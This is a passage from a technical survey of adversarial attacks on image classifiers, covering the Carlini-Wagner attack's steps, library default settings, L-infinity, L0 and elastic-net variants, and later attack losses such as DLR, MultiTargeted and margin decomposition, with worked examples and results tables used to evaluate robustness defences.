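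- *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence with strong resistance to standard gradient attacks but almost no accuracy under an attack with a scale-invariant logit loss. Saturation would produce this pattern, though so could other faults.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) is the clearest recent case, although it concerns undefended classifiers. It tested models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The study ran PGD for 20 steps on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, all correctly classified, and checked whether every entry of the gradient was exactly zero.

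For a ResNet-20 network trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 images. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the empty ones, because the average probability of the wrong class was 0 for the filled bubbles and about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ for the empty ones. The latter probability corresponds to a lead of about 48, which is between the thresholds of 17 and 103.

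The study traces the zero gradients to 32-bit arithmetic and to TF32, a faster format with fewer significant digits, and uses a modified logit loss to avoid them. Also training ResNet-20 on less clear-cut marks reduced their number to 23 for filled bubbles and 156 for empty ones. This suggests that an easy task can be enough to cause saturation.

Counting zero gradients is a simple check, but it misses cases where the correct class's entry in the gradient has been rounded to zero and the remaining gradient may point the wrong way. Recording the top logit's lead over the second-highest logit detects both problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lead above about 17 means that the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is no longer reliable.

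## Running the Carlini-Wagner attack, step by step

A working attack needs more than a good loss. The solver also has to keep every pixel valid, find a suitable weight c, and choose among the many images it passes through. For the L2 distance, Carlini and Wagner put these parts together in one objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(m(x′), −κ), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The solver changes w, which has one entry per pixel value and no bounds, and the formula for x′ turns w into an image. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, provides a program for most of the procedure, which runs as follows:

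1. Set κ, normally to 0, and start with a small weight such as c = 0.001.
2. Convert the original image to w, using w_i = arctanh(2x_i − 1).
3. Compute x′ and its logits, and from them the distance, the margin and the objective.
4. If the target class leads by at least κ and x′ is closer to x than every earlier success, store x′.
5. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to w by backpropagation, and update w with Adam.
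6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 up to 10,000 times.
7. Lower c if any image in the run succeeded, and raise it otherwise. Return to step 2 until the search has tried a set number of weights.
8. Round the closest stored image to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. Check its label, and repair the image if the label has changed.

Because of step 4, the result is the closest success from any iteration under any c, so a bad final value of c does not make it worse. The program records the squared distance, so users have to take the square root before comparing it with published figures. For example, an L2 distance of 0.17 appears as about 0.029.

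### Keeping the pixels between 0 and 1

L-BFGS-B enforces the box constraint itself, but Adam does not, so Carlini and Wagner tried three methods of enforcing it with each loss. These methods can fail in different ways.

Projected gradient descent can interfere with solvers that have momentum, which carry part of each step into the next. If a pixel has been getting brighter for many steps, the solver keeps pushing its value up after it reaches 1, and clipping it back to 1 undoes the push every time.

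With clipped gradient descent, x + δ itself can leave the box. A pixel at 1.3 then counts as 1.0 in the loss. Small changes to the pixel don't affect the loss, so its loss gradient is zero even if a darker value would help. Only the distance term can bring the pixel back, and only if it uses the unclipped value.

The change of variables avoids both problems because ½(tanh(w) + 1) lies between 0 and 1 for every w. But the curve flattens as x′ approaches 0 or 1, because its slope with respect to w is ½(1 − tanh²(w)), which equals 2x′(1 − x′). The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed to darken a pixel by 0.01 if each step changes w by 0.01.

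| Pixel value | w | Slope | Steps to darken by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.020 | 35 |
| 1 | 7.60 | 0.0000005 | 530 |

A pure white pixel would need an infinite w, so the program moves it slightly inwards, which gives the 7.60 in the last row. A pure black pixel would need a w of minus infinity, so the program moves it inwards too. Adam partly compensates for the small slope because it scales each entry's step by the recent size of that entry's gradient. Its steps can also exceed the learning rate while the gradient is growing. Pure black and white pixels still respond late, so a short run with a small learning rate is riskier on MNIST, which has black backgrounds, than on photographs.

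The results don't show that the change of variables is better than projection. For the hinge max(m, 0), the targeted test on MNIST gave these mean L2 distances, all with a success rate of 100%:

| Method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipped descent | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projected descent | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

Clipping increased the distance by 12% to 24%. Projection matched the change of variables for the easiest target and gave distances about 2% smaller for the other two, despite the expected trouble with momentum. In the earlier untargeted test, the change of variables did better than projection. Both methods seem reasonable, and an implementation isn't a weaker attack just because it uses projection.

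### The solver and its starting points

Carlini and Wagner compared standard gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam needed far fewer iterations. In 92% of cases, it came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations, so running it longer usually improves the result only slightly. They still ran 10,000 iterations to be safe.

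More iterations don't help a solver that has stopped in a local minimum, so the paper recommends several random starting points. Each is drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In a space with this many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. A random start is therefore almost always about as far from the original as that example, but in a different direction. Carlini's program instead starts every run at the original image.

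### The search for c

For a ReLU network and the hinge, some finite c always gives the right minimiser, but its value differs from image to image. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. When they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and the distances grew when c was above 1.

Carlini and Wagner also compared the smallest successful c with the best c for the same image. The smallest gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Choosing the smallest c therefore works well, but in nearly a third of cases another value would have given a noticeably smaller perturbation. Storing the closest adversarial example found during the whole search recovers some of this loss, since the search tries larger values of c on its way to the smallest.

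Carlini's program multiplies c by 10 until the attack first succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the earlier example with a margin of 4 − 2s and the squared distance, every c of 2 or more gives the correct distance of 2. If the solver finds the minimum each time and a tie counts as a success, a nine-step search goes as follows.

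| Step | c | Distance | Target reached? | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | no | 0.001 and ? |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | 0.01 and ? |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 and ? |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 and ? |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | yes | 1 and 10 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2 | yes | 1 and 5.5 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 2 | yes | 1 and 3.25 |
| 8 | 2.125 | 2 | yes | 1 and 2.125 |
| 9 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | no | 1.5625 and 2.125 |

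Steps 6 to 9 don't improve the result here, because the penalty is exact and the solver is perfect. They matter on a real network, where distances tend to grow with c and the first c that succeeds may be up to ten times too large.

Multiplying by ten lets the search work across very different logit scales. If the logits were 100 times larger, as on a distilled network, the threshold would fall to 0.02. The search would then fail at 0.001 and 0.01 and succeed at 0.1, leaving six steps for bisection instead of four.

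If the search has ten or more steps, the program uses the last step to rerun the smallest c that succeeded. If no c has succeeded by then, it tries c = 10¹⁰ instead.

### Rounding to real pixel values

The steps so far treat pixel values as continuous, but a saved 8-bit image has only the levels 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem, then round each value to the nearest level. Rounding erases any change smaller than half a level and can enlarge others to a full level. Because the solution lies at the edge of the target region, the rounded image may no longer be classified as the target. To restore the target label, they run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their experiments, and they report success rates for the rounded images.

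Rounding matters more when the perturbation is smaller. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 moves every pixel by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely changes the outcome. The mean L2 distance of 1.36 on MNIST corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 12 levels per pixel. On CIFAR-10, the mean of 0.17 is spread over 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, a root-mean-square change of less than one level per value. Rounding errors spread evenly between −½ and +½ of a level would have an L2 length of about 0.06 on such an image, more than a third of the perturbation's length.

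Carlini's program returns the image without rounding it. A user who wants valid images has to round the output, check the label again and recompute the distance.

Rounding also lets us check published distances. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart in L∞ distance. For the distilled CIFAR-10 network, the paper gives a mean L∞ distance of 0.002 for the easiest target. Even if the roughly 20% of images that the network already misclassifies count as zero distance, the mean must be at least about 0.003, so 0.002 must be a misprint.

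### Defaults in the original code and in libraries

Many people run the attack through a library, often with its default settings. Foolbox, a widely used attack library, keeps the values from Carlini's program. Other libraries run the attack with much less computation. Baidu (2019) included a port in its Perceptron robustness benchmark, and ARES is a library from a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University. MindSpore documents the MindArmour library in *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*. The first row of the table gives the settings Carlini and Wagner used to compare the seven losses.

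| Source | Values of c | Iterations per c | Learning rate | First c | Largest total of iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 10,000 | not stated | not stated | 200,000 |
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Baidu | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| MindSpore | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 800 |

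These totals are for one image and one target. A best-case attack on a ten-class model has to try nine targets, which takes up to 810,000 iterations per image with the original defaults. For this reason, Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, calls the attack impractical for training robust models.

The number of search steps limits how large the weight c can get, as well as how precisely the search can set it. Starting at 0.001 and multiplying by 10, the search can reach c = 100,000 in nine steps. Baidu's port also multiplies by 10, and its five steps stop at 100. If ARES does the same, its four steps stop at 10, and every image that needs a larger c counts as a failure of the attack. A reader who doesn't know the settings could mistake those failures for robustness.

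Carlini's program departs from the paper in several ways:

- It tries nine values of c instead of 20.
- It has a single starting point and no rounding.
- It computes the loss in the equivalent form max(m + κ, 0).
- It expects pixels between −0.5 and 0.5. With an image scaled from 0 to 1, the conversion to w is undefined for every pixel brighter than one half.

The option for stopping a run early has two meanings. In the L2 program, it ends a run when the objective has fallen by less than 0.01% over a tenth of the iterations, which saves time with little loss. The copy of the program distributed with the later elastic-net attack switches the option off. Foolbox switches it on, but its documentation describes it as stopping the run as soon as any adversarial example is found. If the code did this, the image would barely have crossed the boundary and the solver would have no chance to bring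 it closer to the original, so it is worth reading the source before relying on the default.

A small difference between implementations can make an attack much less effective. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) scores attacks by how closely their results follow the best result from any tested attack. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, a fixed-budget attack with automatic step sizes, scored 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, scored 26%. *AttackBench* traces the low score to ART's default of five random starting points instead of one, which used up the allowed model queries before the attack had explored smaller distances. The Carlini-Wagner attack has at least as many settings that can go wrong in this way.

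### Confidence and transfer to other models

With κ above 0, the loss can keep falling after the target class has the largest logit, until that logit exceeds every other by κ. For κ = 20, the target must become about 500 million times as probable as the next most probable class.

Since κ is a difference between logits, the same value can require a small perturbation on one model and a large one on another. With the earlier margin of 4 − 2s and no box constraint, raising κ from 0 to 20 increases the required distance from 2 to 12, where the margin reaches −20. If all logits were ten times larger, the margin would be 40 − 20s, and κ = 20 would require a distance of only 3. Adversarial examples from two studies that both report κ = 20 may therefore differ in strength. Reporting κ together with the top class's typical logit lead on clean images would be more informative.

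A larger κ also requires a larger c. In the example with margin 4 − 2s, the threshold for c rises from 2 to 12, so a search that stops at 10 does not reach it.

The main use of κ is to make adversarial examples that also fool other models. Szegedy and colleagues had achieved this by scaling up perturbations after finding them, whereas κ sets a margin that the search itself must meet. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked the first with κ from 0 to 40, and tested the resulting examples on the second. The success rate rose linearly with κ up to about 20 and then levelled off at almost 100%. When the second network was distilled, the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

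The attacker measures κ on the first network, which was an ordinary one in both tests, so the distilled network's large logits can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the distilled network's class boundaries agree less well with those of the first network, so an image has to go further into the target region for both networks to assign it to the target class. Carlini and Wagner don't report how large the perturbations were at κ = 20 or κ = 40, so it is hard to judge how visible they would be.

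Carlini and Wagner conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should check that the defended model resists both a direct attack and high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended model. The second check still works when the defence has made the defended model's gradients useless.

### The L∞ attack

Gradient descent handles the L∞ norm badly. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm depends only on the larger change, so its gradient reduces only that one. Suppose it does so by 0.02 per step, while the loss term increases both changes by 0.01. After one step the changes are 0.49 and 0.50, and after another they are 0.50 and 0.49 again, so the largest change never falls below 0.50.

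Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · max(m(x + δ), −κ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, both pixels are above the threshold, so both receive the push of 0.02. They move to 0.49 and 0.48 and continue downwards together. The paper prints δ_i in the penalty instead of |δ_i|. Taken literally, this would let the attack darken pixels without penalty, so the absolute value must be intended.

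The threshold τ starts at 1, where the penalty has no effect because no pixel can change by more than 1. If the solution keeps every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves the problem again, starting from the previous solution. Otherwise it stops. It takes 18 reductions to bring τ below 0.16, the mean distance for random targets on MNIST, and 42 to bring it below 0.013, the mean on CIFAR-10. Because each reduction lowers τ by 10%, the attack may stop even though a slightly smaller perturbation exists.

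The attack starts with a very low value of c and doubles it until the attack succeeds or c exceeds a fixed limit. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, keeps this scheme, with an initial c of 0.001 and a factor of 0.9 for τ.

Baidu's L∞ port instead puts the plain maximum into the objective, which Carlini and Wagner had found to work poorly. Its gradient is also +1 for the most-changed pixel whether that pixel has become brighter or darker. The sign is wrong for a darkened pixel, so the distance term pushes it further from its original value. Distances from this port are valid upper bounds if the images have the right label, but they may be far too large.

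### The L0 attack, and the elastic-net attack for L1

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool and removes pixels one by one:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, estimate how much its change contributed to the success, by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
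4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the last solution. Stop when it fails, and return the last success.

Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, and the margin falls at rates of 0.5, 6 and 4 per unit of change. Multiplying each change by its rate gives contributions of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.80. The attack freezes the first pixel because it contributes the least, although it changed the most. A simpler rule would freeze the pixel that changed the least, which is the second one, but that pixel contributes four times as much as the first. On average, that rule increased the number of changed pixels by 50%.

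The formula in the paper freezes the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change, without taking absolute values. A pixel that helps the attack has a negative product, so it would freeze the most useful pixel first. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) uses absolute values, which gives the behaviour described in the paper's text.

The L0 program differs from the paper in other ways. It starts at c = 0.001 instead of 0.0001 and stops raising c at 2 million instead of 10 billion. To save time, it can freeze several pixels in each round, up to nine when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed. In this program, the early-stopping option ends the search at the first success. Switching it off to search more thoroughly breaks the program, because the only line that returns a success depends on it. The attack then raises c to its limit and reports a failure. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*,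 an index of problems that users report, lists the same complaint about the L∞ program.

The L0 attack finds a minimal set of pixels, in the sense that it could not remove another one. This may not be the smallest possible set, because a pixel frozen early might have belonged to a smaller one. JSMA instead starts with no pixels and adds them.

*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) extends the attack to L1, which Carlini and Wagner's paper does not cover, by adding a term to the L2 objective. This elastic-net attack minimises c · max(m, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², so β = 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. The tanh variables did not work, as the results hardly changed with β. Chen and colleagues instead take a gradient step on the other two terms, then move every pixel back towards its original value by β. A pixel within β of its original value returns to it exactly, which leaves many pixels unchanged.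 With β = 0.01 and an original value of 0.40, a pixel that has moved to 0.45 goes back to 0.44, while one at 0.405 goes back to 0.40. The standard algorithm moves pixels back by β times the step size. With the initial step size of 0.01, the published version therefore penalises L1 100 times as strongly as its objective implies, so β is best tuned. Chen and colleagues report that their examples transferred from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one with a success rate of nearly 99%.

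### Results against the attacks of 2016

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. Each table cell gives the mean distance for their attack, then the lowest mean for an earlier attack, which is DeepFool for L2, JSMA for L0, and the iterative gradient sign method for L∞. The iterative gradient sign method takes many small steps of equal size in every pixel and keeps the total change within a limit ε. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked.

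| Distance and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest | 1.36 / 2.11 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.32 / 0.91 |
| L0, easiest | 8.5 / 17 | 5.9 / 20 | 48 / none |
| L0, random | 16 / 45 | 13 / 58 | 410 / none |
| L∞, easiest | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.0092 / 0.0078 | 0.004 / 0.004 |
| L∞, random | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.006 / 0.01 |
| L∞, hardest | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.019 / 0.023 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

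The Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image. The single-step gradient sign method reached a random target only 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, and it almost never reached the hardest target.

The gains are largest for L2 and L0. Carlini and Wagner report 2 to 10 times lower distortion, which slightly overstates the gains. On MNIST, the L2 distance fell by a factor of only 1.55. The factor of 10 comes from a comparison with the weaker of two versions of JSMA, and against the better version the largest factor is about 6. The comparison with DeepFool is also uneven, because DeepFool was designed for speed and takes only a few steps, while the Carlini-Wagner figure is the best of nine long searches. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

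The ImageNet results for JSMA are missing because the attack requires too much computation. It examines every pair of input values, or about 2³⁶ pairs per step for a 299 × 299 image in three colours. Carlini and Wagner did not run this version and recorded it as always failing. Examining single values instead made the attack feasible, but its success rate fell sharply.

Carlini and Wagner's strongest claim about ImageNet is that they could give an image any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. One level is 1/255 ≈ 0.0039, close to the mean of 0.004 for the easiest target. The mean for random targets is 0.006, about one and a half levels, and the mean for the hardest target is about two and a half levels. So the claim holds for some labels on each image, but not for every label on every image. Even a change of two or three levels would be hard to see.

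One cell in the table contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the L∞ attack needed a distance of 0.0092, while the iterative gradient sign method needed 0.0078. The 18% difference is about a third of one pixel level, and the 10% steps in τ may account for part of it. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a smaller distance than the iterative method for random or hard targets on the same network. But an L∞ evaluation that measures the distance to the nearest misclassification depends on the easiest target, so it is safer to run both attacks and keep the smaller distance for each image.

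## Where the margin loss falls short, and the losses proposed since

Since 2016, most work on attack losses has concerned fixed-budget attacks. A typical test uses CIFAR-10 models that have had adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The result is the robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

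Most of these attacks are untargeted. With the margin loss, they maximise the largest wrong logit minus the logit of the correct class y. This untargeted margin starts negative and becomes positive when the attack succeeds, whereas m does the opposite.

### The scale of the logits

Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no label, but it multiplies the margin by 100. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, cancel the scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. Let Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎, Z₍₃₎ and so on be the logits sorted from largest to smallest. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss for an untargeted attack is

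DLR = −(Z_y − largest Z_i with i ≠ y) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

For the cat picture, with logits 10, 6 and 2, this gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Logits of 1,000, 600 and 200 give −400/800, which is also −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image keeps its correct label and becomes positive when the attack succeeds. For example, the altered logits 7.9, 8.2 and 2.4 give 0.3/5.8 ≈ 0.05.

The targeted version has a different denominator:

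−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

With the untargeted denominator, a target in third place would make the two differences equal, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. Including the fourth logit prevents this, so the targeted version needs at least four classes. If the cat picture had a fourth class, "ship", with a logit of 0, the loss would be −4/9 ≈ −0.44 for "dog" and −8/9 ≈ −0.89 for "truck". The loss compares the target only with the correct class, so it can be positive while some other class has the largest logit. This doesn't matter if any wrong label counts as a success, but a strictly targeted attack must also check that the predicted label is the target.

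Scale affects the margin loss less than one might expect from the factor of 100. L∞ attacks usually move each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and multiplying the margin by 100 doesn't change any of the signs. In a minimum-norm attack, the search for c compensates for the scale. Croce and Hein present extreme rescaling as only a theoretical way to defeat the margin loss.

The denominator also makes the gradient depend on a third logit, which may matter more. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, the derivatives of the DLR loss are −1/16 for cat, 1/8 for dog and −1/16 for truck, compared with −1, 1 and 0 for the untargeted margin. DLR therefore puts twice as much weight on raising the dog logit as on lowering the cat logit. If the second and third logits are almost equal, the weight on the correct class is close to zero.

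Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. With APGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR. With a fixed step size and momentum, the margin loss and DLR performed almost equally, at 50.42% and 50.47%. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

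Such averages can depend heavily on one failure, as they do in Schwinn and colleagues' results on 19 models. Of the same three losses, the margin loss was the strongest on 12 models, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. DLR still had the lowest average accuracy, 51.1% against 52.1% for the margin loss, because of a single model with unusually small logits. That model kept 47.78% accuracy under the margin loss but only 21.33% under DLR. Without it, the margin loss is slightly stronger, with an average accuracy of 52.3% against 52.7% for DLR. DLR is therefore useful mainly for avoiding rare but large errors.

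Schwinn and colleagues propose a loss called Jitter. It rescales the logits so that the largest absolute value is 10, applies the softmax and measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Adding random noise to the probabilities makes the attack try more classes. Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 models. Its lead over the next-best loss was 13.8 percentage points on the model with small logits, but at most one point on 16 of the others. Schwinn and colleagues also tuned the amount of noise for each model on 100 images, but made no such adjustment for the other losses.

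### Rivals that take turns

In a targeted attack, the margin loss lowers only the largest of the non-target logits at each step, so two classes can alternate as the highest. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas et al., 2022) gives an example of an APGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image with class 7 as the target. Classes 8 and 9 alternated as the top class, and class 7 never became the top class.

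To see how common this is, Lin and colleagues counted how many times the prediction returned to the same class during an attack. Against a model trained with a method called MMA, it returned at least 10 times for 226 of 512 images at one or more of the distance limits they tried. Against a second model, this happened for 265 of 512 images.

Their remedy, the Minimal Difference loss, adds up the leads of all the classes that are ahead of the target:

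Σ_i max(Z_i + δ − Z_t, 0)

The constant δ breaks ties. If two rivals have logits of 6 and 5.9, the target 2 and a fourth class 1, this loss lowers both rivals' logits equally. Unlike cross-entropy, it ignores the fourth class, whose logit is already below the target's. Lin and colleagues set δ to 10⁻¹⁵, which suits 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁵ to a logit of ordinary size doesn't change it, so δ has to be larger.

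They tested the loss on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 16/255, using 20 random starts for each of 10,000 images. APGD with the new loss found on average 0.6% to 4.5% more targeted adversarial examples than APGD with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss. Of the three older losses, the margin loss was the best against six of the seven models.

Lin and colleagues used their loss only within a distance limit, but it should also suit a minimum-norm attack. With δ = 0, the loss is zero exactly where the target wins or ties. Elsewhere it is at least as large as the hinge max(m, 0), because the strongest rival's lead is one of its terms. Any weight c that makes the hinge an exact penalty therefore makes this loss one too.

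### One target at a time

Untargeted attacks have a different problem with rival classes, which appears even when the logits are linear. Suppose the earlier image with a single pixel x has logits of 0 for "cat", 0.3 − x for "dog" and x − 0.7 for "truck". If x starts at 0.45 and can change by at most 0.2, it can range from 0.25 to 0.65. The attack can therefore reach "dog", which has the highest logit when x is below 0.3, but not "truck", which has the highest logit only when x is above 0.7.

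The untargeted margin is the larger of 0.3 − x and x − 0.7. It is lowest at x = 0.5 and rises on both sides. An attack that starts above 0.5 moves right, ends at 0.65 and fails. With a random start, this happens 37.5% of the time. An attack that maximises the dog logit minus the cat logit always moves left and succeeds.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use this observation to build an attack called MultiTargeted. Each restart targets a different wrong class t and maximises Z_t − Z_y. In their one-dimensional example, half of random starts lead the ordinary attack in the wrong direction, so with two starts it succeeds in 75% of runs, while MultiTargeted succeeds in 100%.

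For linear models, Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best attack if it tries every wrong class and the set of permitted images is convex. Each logit difference is linear, so it has no misleading local maximum over a convex set, but the maximum of several differences can have one, as in the example. In a simulation with a million random linear classifiers of three classes, the ordinary attack with two restarts found 96.16% of the existing adversarial examples, and 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues note that one can construct cases where the ordinary attack does better.

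MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of a well-known CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, the lowest result on that model's public leaderboard at the time. It reduced the accuracy of the corresponding MNIST model to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned ordinary attack did slightly better, at 88.21%. The main drawback of MultiTargeted is the computation it requires, since it needs nine targets for ten classes and would need 999 for ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the attack to the wrong classes with the largest logits.

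### When one logit dominates the gradient

The two parts of the margin can also work against each other. One part of the gradient raises the rival's logit and the other lowers the correct class's logit. If they push a pixel in opposite directions, the larger one determines which way it moves. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe an input x = 0 that an attack may move anywhere between −2 and 2. To the right, the correct class's logit initially falls steeply, so the margin's gradient points right. The attack ends at 2, where the label is still correct. The gradient of the rival's logit alone points left, towards −2, where the input would be misclassified as the rival.

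Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance using only the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs. They sum the absolute margin gradient over those pixels where the rival's part is larger, and separately over those where the correct class's part is larger, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. For example, suppose the rival's part is (1, −1, 2) for three pixels and the correct class's part is (2, 4, −1). The first pixel is excluded because both parts are positive. The second adds 3 to the correct class's sum and the third adds 1 to the rival's, so the ratio is 3.

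The margin decomposition attack begins by maximising only one part of the margin. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it maximises either the rival's logit or the negative of the correct logit, alternating between them from one restart to the next. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximises the whole margin. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the distance limit and shrinks to zero.

The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five of the study's 17 models. In the last two columns, the attack runs against each target separately and takes ten times as many steps.

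| Training method | Margin | DLR | Margin decomposition | Margin, each target | DLR, each target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.07 | 53.66 | 52.74 | 52.61 | 52.53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 51.49 | 51.22 | 44.70 | 44.67 | 44.52 |
| Sense | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 48.40 | 35.94 |
| Bilateral | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 57.51 | 38.55 |
| Adv-Interp | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 66.30 | 37.53 |

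Adv-Interp appears to be the most robust of the 17 models under the margin loss, but it ranks tenth under margin decomposition. Trying each target with the plain margin does not solve the problem, since it still leaves Adv-Interp at 66.30%. DLR does much better, perhaps because it puts less weight on the correct class's logit when the other logits are similar. The DLR attacks also adjust their step size automatically, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. Decomposition adds little once DLR is run against each target. A version of decomposition that also tries each target was within 0.3 points of DLR on 14 of the 17 models.

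Ma and colleagues trace part of the imbalance to label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in each training label from the correct class to the others. Label smoothing pushes the wrong logits towards equality and makes their gradients small. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the margin decomposition attack, accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain was an artefact of the weaker PGD attack.

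A simple check for imbalanced gradients is to attack the rival's logit alone. This is weaker than attacking the margin on a model with balanced gradients, as expected, since it ignores half of the objective, but it was stronger on Sense, Bilateral and Adv-Interp. The imbalance ratio is less informative because it describes the starting point and can change during the attack.

### Speed

Cross-entropy can also reach the target in fewer steps. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) used each of four losses to make 1,000 targeted adversarial examples from ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the classifier. They ran every attack for 250 iterations and recorded when the prediction first changed to the target.

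They did this in two experiments. In the first, they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, so losses with larger gradients produced larger steps. In the second, they scaled each step to the same L1 norm for every loss.

| Loss | Iterations, same multiplier | Iterations, same step size | Time for 250 steps of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 | 5.6 s |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 | 5.6 s |
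| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 | 5.7 s |
| Margin loss, κ = 20 | 126 | 95 | 5.8 s |

With steps of the same size, cross-entropy was the fastest and needed the smallest L2 perturbation. The sign method was fastest in the first experiment only because its steps were much larger. The time per iteration hardly differs between losses, so the full Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because of its long search, not its loss.

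Ozbulak and colleagues explain that cross-entropy lowers the original class's logit while raising the target's, whereas using the target logit alone only raises the target's. This explains the difference between 55 and 80 iterations, but not why the margin loss takes 95, since it also lowers the leading rival. With 1,000 classes, many different rivals may lead at some point, and cross-entropy lowers several at once. The study also set separate multipliers for the two logits to obtain a lead of 20, so its update is not exactly the gradient of the margin loss.

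The experiment measures how directly each gradient leads to the target. None of the attacks included a distance term or searched for c, so the results do not show that cross-entropy would find smaller perturbations in a minimum-norm attack.

### A high loss is not a successful attack

Untargeted cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two altered copies of the same CIFAR-10 image. The margins and DLR values in the table follow from the logits the paper reports.

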